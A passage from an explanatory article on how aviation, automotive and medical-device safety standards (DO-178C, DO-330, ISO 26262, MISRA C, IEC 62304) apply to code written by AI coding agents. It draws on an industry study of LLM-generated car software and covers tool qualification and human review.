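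### Four tests for a three-part decision

The strictest coverage rule, for Level A, is *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. The reverser rule has the form "A and (B or C)". Its three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Reverser |
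|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Opens |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stays shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stays shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Opens |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten separate conditions have 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can often be enough.

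Full coverage does not prove that the decision is right. Suppose the agent puts the brackets in the wrong place:

```
if (lever && (weight || spinning)) open_reverser();   /* right */
if ((lever && weight) || spinning) open_reverser();   /* wrong */
```

The wrong version passes all four tests, and they achieve full MC/DC on it. In service, it would open the reverser whenever the wheels were spinning, including during take-off with the lever untouched. Replacing test 2 with "lever not pulled, no weight on the wheels, wheels spinning" exposes the fault and still satisfies the rule, so a coverage tool reports both sets of tests as complete. An engineer who starts from the requirement would probably think of testing a take-off, which is a good reason to have a person read the test cases as well as the coverage figure.

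### When a tool needs qualification

All this checking is expensive, so companies would like to rely on their tools instead. DO-178C allows this if the tool is qualified, and a companion document, DO-330, describes the evidence needed. A tool must be qualified when it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as DO-178C specifies.

The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that writes part of a Level A program could put an error into the aircraft, so it needs TQL-1. A tool that can only fail to detect an error normally needs TQL-5. If the company also uses the tool's clean result to justify skipping other work, the tool needs TQL-4 for Levels A and B.

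For TQL-1, the tool's makers need requirements, a design and tests for the tool itself, about as rigorous as those for Level A flight software. There is no obvious way to do this for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that don't correspond to written requirements. The requirements are lighter for an agent that only reviews code. For TQL-5, the company mainly has to define what the tool should do in its own setting and show by testing that it does. Engineers can test a specific requirement such as "reports every array access without a bounds check", but "finds bugs" is too vague to test. So a narrow AI checker may be easier to qualify than an AI author, although the company would have to review the evidence again whenever the model changed.

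EASA takes the same general approach to AI. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the tool. An AI-based tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper is a discussion paper on AI tools in general, not a binding rule about coding agents.

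A coding agent can therefore work on aircraft software today without being qualified, provided people check everything it writes. Checking "fully" rules out reading only a sample of the changes, and checking "independently" probably rules out using a second copy of the same model. Using a different company's model would not be enough either, because if nobody checks its verdicts, it is another tool whose output the developer relies on. The agent saves typing, but reviewers have at least as much to read as before.

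### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for cars. It rates hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious, according to how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the harm. (ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level.) For tools, the standard has a procedure of its own:

1. The company asks whether a fault in the tool could put an error into safety-related software or let one through. For a coding agent the answer is plainly yes.
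2. It judges how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch such an error: high, medium or low.
3. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, which needs no qualification. Medium and low give levels 2 and 3, which do.

A company that reviews and tests all of an agent's code can argue for level 1. The outcome depends on the second step, where the company judges its own process. The company could give that judgement some support by planting known faults, as suggested earlier for measuring reviewers.

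At level 3, for the most serious hazards, the standard's preferred methods are to validate the tool or to show that its makers followed a safety standard. A good record in earlier projects is more acceptable as evidence for less serious hazards, and it counts only for the version used in those projects. Model providers often replace their models within months, so a model may be replaced before its record is long enough to be useful.

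### How a model differs from a code generator

Car and aircraft makers have used code generators for decades. Typically, an engineer draws a control system as a diagram, simulates it and uses a tool to turn the diagram into C. MISRA, the consortium behind the best-known coding rules for such software, compares this process to compilation because both translate a program from a higher-level form into a lower-level one (MISRA, 2025).

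Engineers can run the diagram, so it serves as the test oracle. ISO 26262 requires them to run the same test cases on the diagram and the generated code and compare the results, a form of differential testing. They can't run a sentence asking an agent for a speed limiter, so they have nothing to compare the code with until somebody writes tests or builds a model.

The second difference is repeatability. Given the same version, settings and diagram, a conventional generator should produce the same code every time. Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, points out that AI results are probabilistic, which makes AI a poor fit for a qualification process designed for predictable tools. Fixing the model's version and turning off randomness can make its output more repeatable, but rewording the request may still change the whole function. Testing a model on one request may therefore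 reveal less about the next than testing a conventional generator on one diagram, because the generator translates each kind of block by a fixed rule.

An agent can draft the diagram and a qualified generator can write the code from it. People can review the diagram, which is usually shorter than the code, and run it before the generator produces any C. They still have to check that the diagram does what the aircraft or car needs.

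Charrier concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. This comes from one speaker's slide, marked as work in progress, and is not a resolution of the June 2026 workshop. It is a fair reading of the current rules if the human verifies the output. Approving the output without reading it does not satisfy DO-178C, even though a human is nominally in the loop. EASA similarly warns that, for AI systems in general, simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

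ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* lists a draft of ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026, but it mainly covers products that contain machine learning. A revised standard could specify what evidence an authority will accept for an AI tool, but someone would still have to produce that evidence, which may take longer than agreeing on the text.

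### MISRA's rules and AI-written code

MISRA C is a set of guidelines for avoiding the parts of the C language most likely to cause mistakes. The 2025 edition contains 223 guidelines, according to *MISRA* (Banks, 2025). Banks chairs the working group that writes them.

These rules are somewhat looser for code from conventional generators. Jill Britton of Perforce, a company that sells checking tools, told Flaherty (2025), in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, that humans never read or modify such code. A rule against names in which the letter l could be mistaken for the digit 1 is pointless if nobody reads the names. Humans need to read an agent's code, so this reasoning doesn't justify loosening the rules for it.

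MISRA C:2025 apparently holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code. Rozenau (2025) reports this in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, on the blog of Parasoft, which sells checking tools and has a member in the MISRA working group. DEVOPSdigest's *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* adds that the guidelines do not recommend applying the relaxed categories for generated code to AI-written code. Neither MISRA's own introduction to automatic code generation nor its *Frequently asked questions* mentions AI. The position makes sense, but a company should check the wording in its licensed copy of the guidelines before citing it to an assessor.

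Rozenau also writes that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for AI-written code. Certified products usually do require them, though much of that requirement comes from the surrounding process. Banks stresses that engineers should apply MISRA C within a documented process that meets a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178C. He calls it a myth that code is good if the compiler and the checker give no warnings.

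### The AUMOVIO study

An October 2026 study shows that a count of warnings can be misleading. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant they built for AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier. They compared its output with code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written for production vehicles. The researchers work for AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, which hosts the assistant's models.

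They collected more than 6,000 functions and set aside 822 for the test, 574 in C and 248 in C++. A model had to write each function from its name, inputs, documentation and, where available, the full text of its requirements. Simple pattern-matching programs then counted violations of two sets of rules, one about coding and one about architecture (how the parts of the software fit together). The rules were inspired by industry standards such as MISRA but were not the standards themselves. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

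| Who wrote the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained further on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |

In C, every model had fewer violations than the engineers. In C++, the engineers had the fewest coding violations, and the differences in architecture were tiny.

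Zinovyeva and colleagues concluded from the code that the C result reflects how the checkers score it. The models add safety checks everywhere, such as confirming that a pointer points to valid data before using it. Engineers often omit such a check because they know the calling function has already made it. The checker can't take the caller into account, so it counts the omission as a violation.

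One of the study's examples has a requirement that engine speed stay between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute. Two invented versions of the central line show the problem:

```
return (e->rpm >= 800U) && (e->rpm <= 6000U);
return (e != NULL) && (e->rpm >= 800U) && (e->rpm <= 60000U);
```

The first line has the right limits and is safe if every caller supplies real data. A checker like AUMOVIO's would probably give it a lower score because it lacks a check. The second line has the check but also an extra zero in its limit, so it accepts 60,000 revolutions per minute. The checker would not flag it, because coding rules don't cover how fast an engine may turn.

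Zinovyeva and colleagues note that extra checks take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code can take to run. The checks can also make certification harder. If no caller can ever supply a null pointer, a test of the whole program can't reach the branch that handles one, and the engineers have to explain the gap in coverage.

The researchers didn't compile or run any of the generated functions, so the study doesn't show which code worked better. The models they used are also well behind the best of October 2026. That gap affects the scores more than the argument about the checkers, because a stronger model can learn the patterns a checker rewards at least as well as a weaker one.

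Other studies suggest that violation counts fall quickly when models are given instructions. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) found that none of the models it tested wrote MISRA-compliant C++ by default. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* reports achieving that reduction by giving four models condensed versions of the rules. This is useful for a company that has to remove violations anyway, but it doesn't mean that 83% of the dangerous mistakes are gone.

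Nine AUMOVIO developers also tried the assistant for two weeks on their own projects. It had separate commands for writing, editing and checking code, so developers could run a check themselves instead of relying on the agent to start one. Checking was narrowly the most used command, with four votes to three each for writing and editing. Asked whether the output followed the rules, one developer answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never". Zinovyeva and colleagues say that qualified engineers must review everything the assistant produces. They also recommend human approval gates and a log of the prompts, the model used and the checkers' reports.

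### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the main standard for developing medical software, divides software into three classes in its 2006 edition, as amended in 2015. A failure in Class A can't lead to injury, one in Class B can lead to a minor injury, and one in Class C can lead to death or serious injury. Class C software needs the most evidence, including a detailed design for each unit. An insulin pump's dosing software would normally be in Class C.

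Under the standard, the manufacturer may change controlled parts of the software only in response to an approved change request, so somebody has to approve the task before a coding agent's edit can become part of the product. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must also control the tools and settings that could affect the software. These would naturally include the model's version and the agent's standing instructions, although the standard predates both.

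Unlike DO-330, the standard has no tool qualification levels. Manufacturers normally also follow ISO 13485, a quality management standard that requires them to validate the software they use in their quality system, in proportion to the risk. This requirement probably covers an AI reviewer that can block or release changes. It is less clear whether it covers a chat window in which an engineer asks a question.

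The standard also has a category for software of unknown provenance, which includes earlier code without adequate development records. Code that an agent writes for a particular pump doesn't belong there if the manufacturer keeps the request, the reviews and the test results. If the manufacturer throws them away, the next engineer to reuse the code may have to treat it as software of unknown provenance.

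The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation calls self-validation extremely difficult and recommends independent evaluation where possible, especially for higher-risk software. The reviewer can be a colleague who took no part in the design. For AI-written code, that condition should exclude the engineer who prompted the agent.

Until February 2026, the FDA required each design review for a medical device to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. Its regulation now relies on ISO 13485, which requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists but doesn't explicitly require an independent reviewer. A manufacturer that wants one should write that requirement into its own procedures.

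Changes to a device already on sale may need FDA review first. Under guidance from 2017, a change that strengthens security and has no other effect on the device generally needs no new submission. Replacing `old_random()` with `getrandom()` in the library that checks a pump's dose commands could affect treatment as well as security, because `getrandom()` can fail and the pump might then refuse a dose. Somebody who understands both the code and the patient's situation has to decide whether that matters and record the reasons.

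### Who signs

Each industry has people whose signature carries formal weight.

| | Independence | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | For 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, the verifier must not be the developer | In Europe, a compliance verification engineer in the design organisation; in the US, an FAA specialist or an authorised delegate |
| Cars | For ASIL D, the safety assessor must be independent of the developing department in management, resources and release authority | The named person responsible for release to production |
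| Medical devices | IEC 62304 sets no general rule; the FDA recommends it | The approver named in the manufacturer's procedures |

In the European Union, a medical-device company must appoint a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who makes sure that the company properly checks each device before releasing it.

The people who approve certified aviation, automotive and medical software mostly sign for a finished product or a body of evidence, not individual commits. The standards largely let the company decide who approves those. An aircraft supplier sets this out in a plan that it gives the certification authority early in the project. The plan is the right place to say that agents will write code, which steps people will verify, and which tools, if any, the supplier will rely on without checking their output. If the authority learns about the agents only at the end, it may ask the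 supplier to repeat a year of reviews.

The standards also don't settle who the "developer" is when a model writes the code. Suppose Maria Keller asks an agent for part of the reverser software. The safest reading is that she is the developer, so she can't also be the independent verifier. Under DO-178C, where independence is necessary, the person who writes the tests for the detailed requirements should not be the person who wrote the code. If Tom Osei has the same agent write those tests, the company appears to comply because two people are involved, but the code and the tests may share a misunderstanding about the brackets. Tom should therefore work out the expected results himself, from the requirement, before the agent writes the tests.
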